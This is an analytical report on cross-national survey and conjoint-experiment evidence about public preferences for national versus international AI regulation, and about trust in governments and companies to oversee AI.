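International proposals can win more than half of their contests against national ones even if three out of four people would prefer national rules, all else being equal. In an invented example with the features of this experiment, 24% of people always choose the international proposal. The other 76% look first at safety, then at who develops the rules, and if the proposals match on both, they choose the national one. An international and a national proposal match on both features a quarter of the time. The 76% choose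 national rules in that quarter of the contests and split evenly in the rest, so they pick the international proposal 37.5% of the time. The international option then wins 0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 37.5%, or 52.5% of the contests, which is almost the same as the experiment's actual result.

Other researchers still think the average is useful, and *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends it as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences. Which side is right depends on the question. A party choosing its platform may well want to know how strongly people feel, since people with strong views are more likely to act on them. But the 3-point gap cannot support the claim that "most people want international AI rules". The 12-point gap for safety is stronger evidence of a majority preference, though in principle the same objection applies.

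### Five publics for international rules, one against and one undecided

Results differ clearly among the seven countries, which the average does not show. The first results column in the table gives the gap between international and national rules in percentage points, with its 95% margin of error. The next column converts that gap into contests won, using the calculation above.

| Country | International minus national | Contests won by international rules | Safety minus innovation | Government minus firms |
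|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 (±3.1) | 56% | +14.2 | −3.0 |
| India | +5.4 (±2.8) | 55% | +3.0 | +1.6 |
| Brazil | +4.6 (±1.6) | 54% | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| Germany | +4.2 (±1.3) | 54% | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 (±2.9) | 53% | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| United States | +0.4 (±1.3) | 50% | +16.8 | +2.8 |
| China | −4.0 (±1.3) | 46% | +1.3 | +10.5 |

People in South Africa, India, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. The margins of error are wide in South Africa, India and the United Kingdom because very few people with little education took part there. Only 3% of the British sample had little education, and weighting made some respondents in these three countries count 16 or 17 times as much as the average respondent. By a standard approximation, the Indian and South African samples of about 2,000 people each are only as precise as random samples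 of about 300. The overall pattern is the same without the weights, but weighting cannot account for the many Indians who are not online.

Americans split almost exactly in half. The result was nearly the same in the Fox News poll of May 2026, which used a quite different method and asked about coordinating AI regulation with other countries.

Chinese respondents chose national rules in about 54% of contests. They cared much more about who develops the rules, and preferred government to firms by 10 points, the largest such gap of any country. As a result, they chose international safety rules developed by governments over a random alternative 54% of the time, compared with 58% for the same rules at national level. Chinese respondents therefore mildly preferred national control but did not reject international rules. Respondents in an authoritarian state may also be careful about what they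 tell a pollster, although the Chinese government has promoted an initiative on global AI governance.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less keen on international rules because their countries have an advantage to protect, as research on trade and environmental policy has also found. Mistrust between the two countries may contribute. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2026) reports that Americans and Chinese each trust their own government most on AI governance and the rival power least. These explanations are plausible but hard to test with seven countries. Germany, India and the United Kingdom are also among the ten leading AI countries in the ranking the researchers used, and people there preferred international rules.

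Support for international rules is weakest in the two countries whose companies an international AI agency would most need to inspect. It is strongest in South Africa, which would probably have few frontier developers to inspect.

The preference for safety also varied a lot, from very strong in the United Kingdom and Germany to close to zero in China. Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries prefer safety, but in China and India the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It reaches that standard in both countries when the researchers leave out the weights.

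In Brazil and South Africa, people slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms, although the South African result could be due to chance. This preference appeared only for AI in the workplace, not for policing or war. The researchers suggest that people look to private bodies where they consider the state poorly equipped to deal with a complicated technology. If so, some of the support for international rules in these countries may reflect a wish to bypass the national government.

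### AI in war, and attitudes to sovereignty

The preference for international over national rules was strongest for AI in warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 points for the workplace and 1.6 points for policing. These gaps are equivalent to the international option winning about 54% of contests for warfare, 52% for the workplace and 51% for policing. This pattern makes sense because a country that limits its own weapons gains little unless its enemies do the same, while each country can regulate its police without waiting for others.

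This pattern did not hold in the leading military powers. Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for military AI, and Americans showed no significant preference. The stronger result for warfare comes from the other countries, so it is not evidence that the American public favours international control of military AI. The Maryland questions on autonomous weapons are better evidence of that, although respondents did not compare the treaty with national rules.

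Before the experiment, respondents said whether their country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces [the country's] national sovereignty". Those who agreed clearly preferred international rules for AI, while those who disagreed had practically no preference.

People who object to giving up sovereignty did not show the preference for national rules that one might expect, perhaps because they mind international rules for AI less than international cooperation in general. A simpler explanation is that the proposals gave them nothing to object to, since the phrase "at the international level" came with no mention of foreign inspectors or a loss of national control. The sovereignty question had raised such concerns a few minutes earlier, but only in general terms.

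People who saw AI as a risk cared much more about safety than people who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed much less on whether regulation should be national or international. Growing fear of AI may therefore increase public demand for safety rules from any authority that can supply them, rather than for an international agency in particular.

### Trust does not explain who wants regulation

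Before seeing any proposals, respondents also rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Lundgren and Tallberg then checked which kinds of people agreed most strongly. They had announced the main tests in advance but not this analysis, so it is more open to chance findings.

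Neither trust in the national government or technology companies nor left-right ideology clearly predicted support for regulation. With other traits held constant, people who saw AI as risky scored about 0.6 points higher on support for it than people who saw AI as an opportunity. The differences between the oldest and youngest respondents, and between the most and least educated, were about as large. People who knew more about AI were slightly more supportive.

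This survey provides little evidence that people want AI regulation because they distrust technology companies. The main analysis might have missed an effect because it held perceived risk constant, and people who distrust these companies also tend to see AI as riskier. But the simple correlations with support for regulation are also close to zero, at 0.04 for trust in companies and 0.06 for trust in government. In a second analysis, which compared people who agreed that AI requires regulation with everyone else, those with high trust in technology companies were slightly more likely to agree.

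People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred rules developed by government, and people with more confidence in technology companies preferred them less strongly. Even those who trusted the companies slightly preferred government. People seem to decide whether AI needs rules mainly by how dangerous they think it is, while trust seems to influence who they think should make the rules.

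Economic and social position had a similar effect. People with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job had a preference for safety about 8 points weaker than people with none of these, and a preference for government over firms about 9 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on international rules. A politician who knows mostly well-off professionals may therefore underestimate how much other voters care about safety, but will not be misled about support for international rules.

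### What respondents did not see

The experiment's main limitation as evidence on public support for an AI agency is that the proposals did not mention an institution, inspections, penalties or a list of member states. A respondent who chose "international level" could have had in mind a body like the IAEA, one like ICAO, or a joint declaration that nobody enforces. Lundgren and Tallberg deliberately chose broad features so that people could compare the proposals easily and would not think of particular policies. They acknowledge that this leaves out much of the complexity of real rules.

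In half of the international proposals, technology firms rather than governments would develop the regulation, so an industry code that companies in several countries write for themselves would have counted as international. People did not like the combination of government and international rules significantly more than their views of each feature separately would predict. The experiment therefore offers no sign that people especially want agreements between states.

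The wording may also have helped the safety version. It promised to protect "people's safety against AI harms", while the other version promised "technological innovation in AI" without mentioning people or what they would gain. The short introductions did describe benefits such as productivity and economic growth, partly because the researchers thought innovation can sound abstract. Even so, a proposal to strengthen "people's prosperity through AI" might have done better. The labels "national" and "international" are more neutral, so wording probably had less effect on the small gap between them.

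The survey also ran only once, in December 2025, before the proposals at the UN in September 2026 and before most of the year's advances in AI. The researchers expect preferences to change as people experience AI. They also argue that several governments' AI policies do not match what their citizens want, but that claim depends on how much a government can learn from such preferences.

### A global agreement in more detail

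A larger experiment, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, did describe how an international agreement might work. It surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. The results are preliminary, as the researchers have presented them in slides but do not seem to have published an article.

Respondents compared pairs of proposals for international AI governance that varied at random in four ways:

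| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Participating countries | 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195 |
| Who leads the writing of the proposal | the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | global, multilateral, domestic or none |
| Subject | user data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general |

People had the strongest preference for broad participation. This might be because they expect an agreement with many members to work better, as the researchers had suggested beforehand. A country that stays outside could attract developers who want to avoid the rules. The finding suggests that the public would be less supportive of plans that start with a small group of willing states, at least if the group looks unlikely to grow. But the proposals gave only the number of participating countries, not whether they included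 the United States and China, which would matter far more for frontier AI than whether 80 or 120 countries joined.

Across the six countries, people preferred the UN to lead the drafting of the proposal. The researchers had expected that people might suspect the United States and China of serving their own interests. But leading the drafting is a limited role, because a UN conference could write a treaty and leave its enforcement to national authorities. This part of the experiment did not test whether people would let UN officials inspect a company.

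The enforcement feature comes closer to that question, because domestic enforcement resembles the aviation model and global enforcement is nearer to the nuclear one. Gallego and colleagues report strong support for "some enforcement mechanisms", which suggests that people do not want a purely voluntary agreement. This finding does not show whether they would prefer enforcement by a global body or by their own government. A published version with exact estimates for each country would help answer that.

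When the researchers asked people directly what worried them about AI, autonomous weapons and job losses came up most. Yet in the experiment, proposals to protect user data received the most support. The researchers are not sure why, but suggest that people may expect international rules to work better for privacy than for weapons or jobs. Another possible reason is that people already know privacy rules from everyday life, while an agreement to prevent job losses is hard to picture.

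This is consistent with the finding from the seven-country experiment that people prefer international rules most clearly for warfare. Respondents in that experiment compared national with international rules for the same use of AI, whereas respondents here compared international agreements on different subjects. A person could think that only international rules can control AI weapons and still choose an agreement on data protection because it seems more likely to succeed.

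The six-country experiment has the opposite weakness to Lundgren and Tallberg's. Its respondents saw details of an agreement, but they could not choose national rules instead because every proposal was international. They also rated their support for each proposal separately. The researchers describe support as considerable, and somewhat higher among young and highly educated people. The most direct test would be to offer people a specific international inspection agency and a specific national regulator side by side, but no experiment has done this yet.

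Neither experiment attached a drawback to international rules, such as slower progress or higher prices. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a related conference paper by Gallego and Kuo, tested three kinds of argument on people in the same six countries between April and August 2024. The arguments concerned the risks of AI, the drawbacks of regulating it and ways to control it without government. All three could change support for regulation in most countries, but in most policy areas the arguments about drawbacks reduced it the most. International rules won only 53% of contests when no drawback was attached, so even a modest one could reverse that preference.

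## Confidence in governments and companies to control AI

National governments would have to enforce most AI rules, including any international ones, but many people doubt that their own government could do this well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of US adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Slightly fewer, 59%, have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

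### How many Americans trust neither

The researchers surveyed 5,119 adults from a probability panel between 17 and 23 February 2026 and randomized the order of the two questions.

| Confidence | In the US government to regulate AI effectively | In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 1% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 4% | 6% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 38% |
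| None | 26% | 21% |
| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

The figures don't show that Americans would rather leave AI to the companies, because the two questions set different standards. The question about government was about effective regulation, which a well-meaning government can fail at by acting too slowly, while the question about companies was about responsible behaviour, which depends on motives as much as skill.

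Since 67% of Americans distrust the government and 59% distrust companies, at least 26% must distrust both (67 + 59 − 100). The overlap could be as high as 59%. It would be about 40% (0.67 × 0.59) if the two answers were unrelated, but it is probably higher because people who distrust one institution often distrust others too. Neither a company's promises nor a national regulator would do much to reassure this group.

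The margin of error for the whole sample is only 1.6 points, but the response rate, counted from the original recruitment surveys, is 3%. About 12% of the people invited responded to those surveys, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, 40% of those were still active, and 87% of the active members in the sample answered. People who distrust institutions may also be less willing to answer a research organisation's questions, which would make the true level of distrust higher than the survey found.

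### The parties have changed places

When Gottfried and colleagues asked the same questions in August 2024, under President Joe Biden, Republicans had less confidence in the government than Democrats. By February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term, this had reversed. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, count independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

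| Little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the government: all adults | 62% | 67% |
| In the government: Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| In the government: Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| In companies: all adults | 59% | 59% |
| In companies: Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| In companies: Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Overall confidence in government rose by only five points because the parties moved in opposite directions. Republicans seem to have overtaken Democrats in trust soon after Trump took office. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to a separate survey cited in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

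Many people who rate "the U.S. government" are partly rating the president. But even with their own party in the White House, most Democrats (54%, under Biden) and most Republicans (61%, under Trump) lacked confidence. With the other party in the White House, the share lacking confidence was 20 points higher among Democrats and 9 points higher among Republicans. These differences measure the effect of the president's party only if nothing else changed people's minds between the two surveys, which is a big assumption because AI advanced a lot in those 18 months and the new administration had its own AI policy. The Next Web suggests that the public had noticed Washington's failure to produce a coherent regulatory framework. This could explain why Democrats lost confidence, but not why Republicans gained some.

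The parties divide far more on a question that names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey from early 2026 in which people said whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans answered "better". This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. It is still five times the 13-point gap between the parties on confidence in the government, so the confidence question measures much more than party loyalty.

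Opinion of companies also shifted, although the overall figure stayed at 59%. The election did not change who runs companies, so Democrats may have come to associate the technology industry with the Trump administration. The survey did not collect people's reasons.

An international agreement on AI would have to last through several changes of president. Distrust that persists whoever is in office therefore matters more for the agreement than distrust that shifts from one party's supporters to the other's.

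### The same public says the government has done too little

Although Americans have low confidence in their government, most think it has done too little to regulate AI. In the same Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done "too little", 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". The 1,330 respondents, all adult citizens, answered between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Majorities of Democrats (77%) and independents (72%) chose "too little", as did 53% of Republicans, whose own party led the government.

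People who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country were the most dissatisfied, with 83% saying the government was doing "too little" about AI. But 43% of those who expected a very positive impact said the same.

The two surveys began on the same day. If their results are accurate, at least 32% of Americans (67 + 65 − 100) lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and think it has regulated too little. Among Democrats, the minimum is 51%. These are estimates, because the surveys used different samples and the Annenberg survey has a margin of error of 3.5 points, with a larger margin for each party.

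People can consistently say that the government has done "too little" about AI and have little confidence in its ability to control AI. The first view is a judgement of what the government has done so far, and the second is a forecast of how well it will do. Someone who has watched the government do nothing about a problem for years has good reason to expect little from it, but may still want it to act.

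Some of the doubters expect too much regulation, though. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which runs surveys in all 50 states, asked Americans whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 41% answered "not far enough", 27% answered "too far", and about a third were unsure, with little difference between the parties. People who fear heavy-handed rules may well have no confidence in the government to regulate "effectively", so not all of the 67% necessarily want stronger rules.

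Americans also disagree on whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, with 52% preferring the federal government in the Annenberg survey. Respondents had to choose between the two, so the results don't measure support for an international body.

### Where people trust their government to regulate AI

Americans are unusually distrustful. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and on average 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last. This table groups the results that Stanford HAI published:

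| Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly | Countries |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%), Thailand (70%) |
| 60–69% | Chile and Mexico (67%), Colombia (66%), India (65%), Argentina, Peru and Poland (61%) |
| 50–59% | South Africa, Spain and Switzerland (55%), Italy (50%) |
| 40–49% | Belgium, Germany and Ireland (49%), Brazil, the Netherlands and Turkey (48%), Australia, South Korea and Sweden (46%), France (42%), Canada (40%) |
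| Below 40% | Great Britain (39%), Hungary (33%), Japan (32%), United States (31%) |

Trust is highest in Southeast Asia, where people are also more excited than nervous about AI. Wealth does not explain the ranking very well, because Singapore and Japan are both rich but rank at opposite ends. The ranking does not include China.

The level of trust people report depends on the question. The Pew Research Center also found in 2025 that most people in 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI, and even Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% expressing trust and 47% distrust. Differences of a few points between countries or surveys therefore mean little, but the 50-point gap between Singapore and the United States is too large to dismiss.

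*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a larger study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It asked how much confidence they had in various institutions to "develop and use" AI in the public's best interests. The question concerns governments and companies as users of AI, for instance in welfare offices or banks, rather than governments as regulators.

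| Confidence to develop and use AI in the public interest | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, advanced economies | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| Government, emerging economies | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| Big technology companies, advanced economies | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Big technology companies, emerging economies | 16% | 29% | 55% |

People in both groups of countries had less confidence in their government than in big technology companies, and the difference was much larger in emerging economies. In Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China, 65% to 90% of people had at least moderate confidence in their government. In 13 countries, including the United States, Japan and Italy, at least half did not.

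Argentina and Colombia are also among those 13 countries, although more than 60% of people there told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI. The surveys used different samples and answer scales, which may explain some of the difference. But people can also reasonably want the state to set rules for companies without wanting it to run its own AI systems on citizens' data. Low confidence in a government's use of AI is therefore weak evidence against having it regulate AI.

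Both rankings probably overstate confidence in some governments. According to Stanford HAI, the Melbourne study's online samples can over-represent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, and the Nigerian sample clearly did. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between advanced and emerging economies remained when they controlled for age and education, but they could not control for the reluctance of people in authoritarian states to criticise their government in a survey.

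Demand for AI regulation is not strongest in the countries with the most confidence in government. Across all 47 countries, 70% of people agreed that AI needs regulation, ranging from 48% in India and 57% in the United Arab Emirates to 86% in Finland. People who think the current rules protect them have less reason to ask for more, and Indians were the most satisfied with existing safeguards. In India, 73% considered them adequate, compared with 29% in the United States.

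However, 83% of respondents in the same study were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Many answers about whether a government regulates AI well must therefore be based on a general impression of that government.

### Why people might want rules from a government they distrust

One possible explanation is that people want their government to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so well. They may think officials are too slow or know too little about the technology. They may also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator starts to serve it. Perhaps they would rather have a body independent of politicians regulate AI. Or they may prefer even a poor government regulator to letting companies regulate themselves.

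The surveys did not directly ask people which of these reasons they had, but each reason should affect which kind of regulator they prefer. People who most feared regulatory capture should not want the industry involved. People who wanted independence should prefer an independent body to the government, and people who saw government as a lesser evil should at least prefer it to companies.

The best evidence on support for an independent AI regulator comes from a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers from universities in Italy, Denmark and Britain and from a South Korean research institute asked whether people supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. Majorities in all 11 countries did, from about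 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom, according to a summary of the results in the online magazine Social Europe. The article gives two dates for the fieldwork, spring 2024 and "between 2024 and 2025", both before most of this year's debate about AI safety.

In the Ipsos survey, only 39% of Britons trusted their government on AI. Trust was somewhat higher in Italy (50%) and South Korea (46%), where fewer people wanted an independent authority. This is consistent with the idea that distrust of government creates demand for such an authority, but three countries are far too few to establish a pattern. British support could have other causes, such as familiarity with independent regulators for energy or broadcasting.

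Another problem is that the question asked only whether people supported or opposed the authority, not whether they preferred it to a government ministry. Someone who wanted more regulation and did not mind who carried it out would say yes. In most countries a government would also create the authority, fund it and appoint its leaders, so some respondents may have thought of it as another part of the state.

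The Melbourne researchers did ask about several kinds of regulator, and their results count against a strong preference for independence. People said whether they agreed that each of the following should regulate AI:

| Who should regulate AI | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together | 71% | 17% | 12% |
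| The government and/or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

The independent regulator came last, behind the government, which suggests that distrust of government did not make people look for a more independent body. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which summarises the study, reports that people typically prefer government regulation, or joint regulation with industry, to an independent regulator.

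The difference is small, though. Almost equal shares rejected the two options, and the independent regulator had less support mainly because more people answered "neutral". Some may have been unsure what a "dedicated" AI regulator would be, or may not have seen the need for another agency. The government option also included existing regulators, many of which are already independent of ministers. The two studies are therefore compatible, since most people would welcome an independent authority but don't insist on one.

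Fear of regulatory capture does not seem to be widespread either. People were as willing to let industry help regulate AI as to leave it to government and existing regulators, and 65% thought that the industry should have a regulatory role itself. If many people worried mainly about companies influencing regulators, we would expect them to be more reluctant to give companies a formal role. The answers fit better with doubts about competence, because joint regulation makes more sense to someone who thinks officials lack technical knowledge and need the companies' help. But people could agree with all five options, and many evidently agreed with most, so the table shows what people tolerate more reliably than what they want most.

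Evidence is mixed on whether Americans see government as the lesser evil. Republicans and Democrats both have less confidence in government than in companies, which may suggest that they don't. Yet in the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, Americans slightly preferred rules developed by government to rules developed by technology firms. People may rate a government's performance poorly and still think that making rules is its job.

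It is also possible that trust has little to do with support for regulation, since the same seven-country experiment found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies clearly predicted it. Another part of the 11-country survey also suggests that people think mainly about what AI will do to them. Respondents said how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well. The government was the same each time, so trust in it cannot explain these differences.

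Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules for such AI than right-wing ones, and ideology predicted people's answers better than any other personal characteristic the researchers examined. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear effect of ideology, but they asked whether AI requires regulation in general. Left and right may agree that AI needs rules but disagree when those rules would protect jobs at a cost to business.

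International law got the most support in the Melbourne study, seven points more than government. Distrust of national governments could in theory explain this, but the researchers suggest that people may want international law because AI companies operate across borders. In the 11-country survey, among people who chose a level at which to govern AI, support for the national level was about equal to support for all higher levels combined. Support for the higher levels was divided between bodies such as the EU or the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and global institutions such as the UN.

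## Whom people would trust with international oversight

People who want international rules for AI would still have to accept whoever enforces them. An American might support an inspection agency in Geneva and reject the same agency in Shanghai. The surveys seem to disagree about whom Americans in particular trust. In one, more Americans chose a multinational partnership than their own government, while in another they trusted their own government most.

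### What Americans told RAND

In March and April 2025, RAND, a non-profit research institution, surveyed 2,000 US adults from its own panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population. It asked how important it was that someone monitors and oversees AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 78% rated this at 6 or higher, and 48% gave it a 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*).

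Two other questions in the survey used a scale from 0 to 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). If this one did too, a 6 is only one step above the midpoint, and up to 30% of respondents (78 − 48) may have been fairly lukewarm. The question was also easy to agree with, because it described the overseer as "a responsible entity" and gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples. The answers show that Americans want somebody to oversee very capable AI, but not whom they have in mind.

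The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could pick only one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and the US government and private firms had moderate support.

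These results imply that more than 20% of respondents answered "none of the above". The two partnerships together took more than half of the remaining answers, so the more popular one took more than a quarter of them. Even more respondents chose "none of the above", so its share, N, must be greater than (1 − N)/4, which means N is above 20%. The multinational partnership cannot have won a majority of the sample, because more respondents chose "none of the above".

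Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans favour collaborative arrangements. That is true if the two partnership options are counted together, but a public-private partnership can consist entirely of the US government and American companies. Most respondents probably imagined every option except the multinational partnership as American, and those three options together probably got more votes. Opinion was divided, and the multinational partnership was one of the two most popular choices, but the survey does not show that most Americans want an international body to run advanced AI.

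### What "none of the above" might mean

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. This reading has some support. The list had no "don't know" option, so people without a view had to choose something else, and many people are unsure about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), about a fifth of adults or more in many of the 37 countries could not say how AI would affect jobs. In many middle-income countries, people with lower incomes were especially likely to be unsure. In the RAND survey, people in households earning less than $50,000 a year also chose "none of the above" over a partnership more often than richer people did.

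People who answer "none of the above" when asked whom they would trust most probably mean that they don't trust any of the options. Other surveys have found that distrust of both the US government and AI companies is common, and a person who distrusts both may not expect better from a partnership between them.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey that did offer "not sure" as an answer. In March 2025, the month the RAND survey began, 9% of Americans were not sure whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 16% were not sure about the European Union. Both figures are below the minimum of 20% for "none of the above". The comparison is rough, because choosing a favourite from a list is harder than rating one government, but it suggests that at least some "none of the above" answers express distrust rather than the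 lack of an opinion.

The RAND data also suggest a third group. With their other answers held constant, people who chose "none of the above" cared more about monitoring than those who chose private firms, but less than those who chose the US government or a multinational partnership, so indifference to oversight doesn't fully explain their choice. They also placed less value on American leadership in AI than people who chose any other answer. Some of them may not want anyone to build superhuman AI. The question was worded as if somebody would build it, so "none of the above" was the best way for opponents to object.

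The survey does not distinguish people who have no opinion from people who distrust every institution on the list. This matters to anyone proposing an international body, because the first group might come to support one once they hear more about it, while the second could be much harder to persuade. Offering "don't know" and "I would not trust any of these" as separate answers would have helped.

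### Running AI is not the same as regulating it

The wording "manage and operate" is also a problem, because the same answer in Sargent and colleagues' survey has to cover both bodies that oversee a technology and bodies that run it. The IAEA does not run nuclear power stations and ICAO does not fly aeroplanes, whereas a multinational partnership that operates advanced AI would be more like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. Sargent and colleagues mention proposals for both a "CERN for AI" and an agency modelled on the IAEA that would inspect training facilities and keep a register of approved operators.

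They chose this wording because they thought people would find it easier to say who should run AI systems than to judge an abstract system of governance. They also point to proposals that would let only approved organisations run the most capable models. The wording is reasonable, but it makes the results hard to apply to an inspection agency. Someone who chose "private firms" may think that OpenAI should run its own models and that international inspectors should check them. Someone who would not trust anyone to operate a superhuman system could have even more reason to want an inspector.

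Respondents may not have drawn this distinction. They had already rated the importance of oversight, and "no oversight necessary" makes little sense as an answer to a question about who should operate something. Some probably took the question to be about regulation, as the researchers intended.

"Multinational partnership" is vague as well. It could mean an alliance of governments, but "multinational" is also a common word for a large company that operates in many countries. The researchers also didn't say who the members would be. An American who pictured Britain, Canada and Japan might have answered differently if China had been included.

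### How worry about China pulls against the wish for monitoring

The researchers used a regression to see which attitudes went with which answer. Their method, a multinomial logit, compares every option with one baseline answer, here "none of the above". For each option it estimates

log(P(option) / P(none of the above)) = a + b₁ × monitoring + b₂ × US leadership + b₃ × worry about China + …

Here P is the probability of giving an answer, the three attitudes are people's ratings in the survey, and the remaining terms are for age, income and sex. For the multinational partnership, b₁ is 0.208, so one more point on the monitoring scale multiplies the odds of choosing the partnership over "none of the above" by e^0.208, or about 1.23. If people who rate monitoring at 5 were evenly split between those two answers, then among otherwise similar people who rate it at 10, nearly three times as many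 would choose the partnership as "none of the above".

This table shows the published coefficients as percentage changes in the odds for each extra point. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Choice, compared with "none of the above" | Monitoring is important | US leadership is important | Worried about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +23% | +18% | – |
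| Public-private partnership | – | +28% | – |
| US government | +12% | +26% | +14% |
| Private firms | −9% | +19% | +11% |
| Foreign government | −31% | +27% | – |
| No oversight necessary | −27% | +31% | – |

People who cared more about monitoring leaned most towards the multinational partnership, and about half as strongly towards the US government. People who worried more about China becoming the world leader in AI leaned towards the US government and private firms. This worry made the American options more attractive relative to a multinational partnership, but it did not make people significantly less likely to choose the partnership over "none of the above".

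For a proposed international body, the more useful comparison is between the multinational partnership and the US government, which can be made by subtracting one set of coefficients from the other. Each extra point on the monitoring scale raises the odds of choosing the partnership over the government by about 10%, while each extra point of worry about China lowers them by about 17% and each extra point for valuing US leadership lowers them by about 7%. An American who scores one point higher on all three scales is therefore somewhat more likely to prefer the government. The researchers tested the options only against "none of the above", so these differences are less certain than the ones in the table.

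Many Americans scored high on all three. Seventy-two percent gave a rating of 6 or higher when asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI, and the same share did when asked how worried they would be if China led. Sargent and colleagues write that even among people who see AI as a national competition, those who valued monitoring more were more supportive of a multinational partnership. Their model cannot show this, because it assumes that valuing monitoring has the same effect on everyone, however hawkish they are. They could have tested the claim by letting the effect vary with how worried people were about China.

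According to RAND, people who knew more about AI applications attached more importance to American leadership but were neither more nor less worried about Chinese leadership. This suggests that the worry comes from opinions about China in general. If so, explaining AI to people would do little to reduce it, and better relations between the United States and China might do more.

In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. An international body that seemed to threaten American leadership would therefore probably lose more support among Republicans than among Democrats.

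### Why Li's Americans preferred their own government

Xiaojun Li, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China on how much people trusted different actors "to lead global AI governance efforts". Respondents in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between, according to *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), a summary of a talk about the study.

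This seems to contradict the RAND survey, where the US government was not among the two favourite options. One explanation is that Li reports levels of trust in each actor, while RAND's respondents had to name a single favourite. The same people can produce different winners under the two methods. Take ten invented Americans who rate three options from 0 to 10:

| Group | Multinational partnership | US government | Public-private partnership |
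|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Three people | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Three people | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Average rating | 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |

The multinational partnership wins if a pollster asks for one favourite, with four votes against three for each of the others. If the pollster averages the ratings instead, the US government comes first and the partnership last. Many people in this example find the government acceptable without liking it best, and their single choice doesn't show this. Asking for one favourite also splits the people who want Americans in charge between several options.

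The options also differed. Both of RAND's partnerships could include the US government, so choosing one did not necessarily mean rejecting the government. Respondents may have wanted it to share control with others who could monitor it. The main alternatives Li describes are private bodies or outsiders such as the EU, in which neither the United States nor China has a seat. An American who trusts the US government more than the EU can still prefer a body in which the US government is one of several members.

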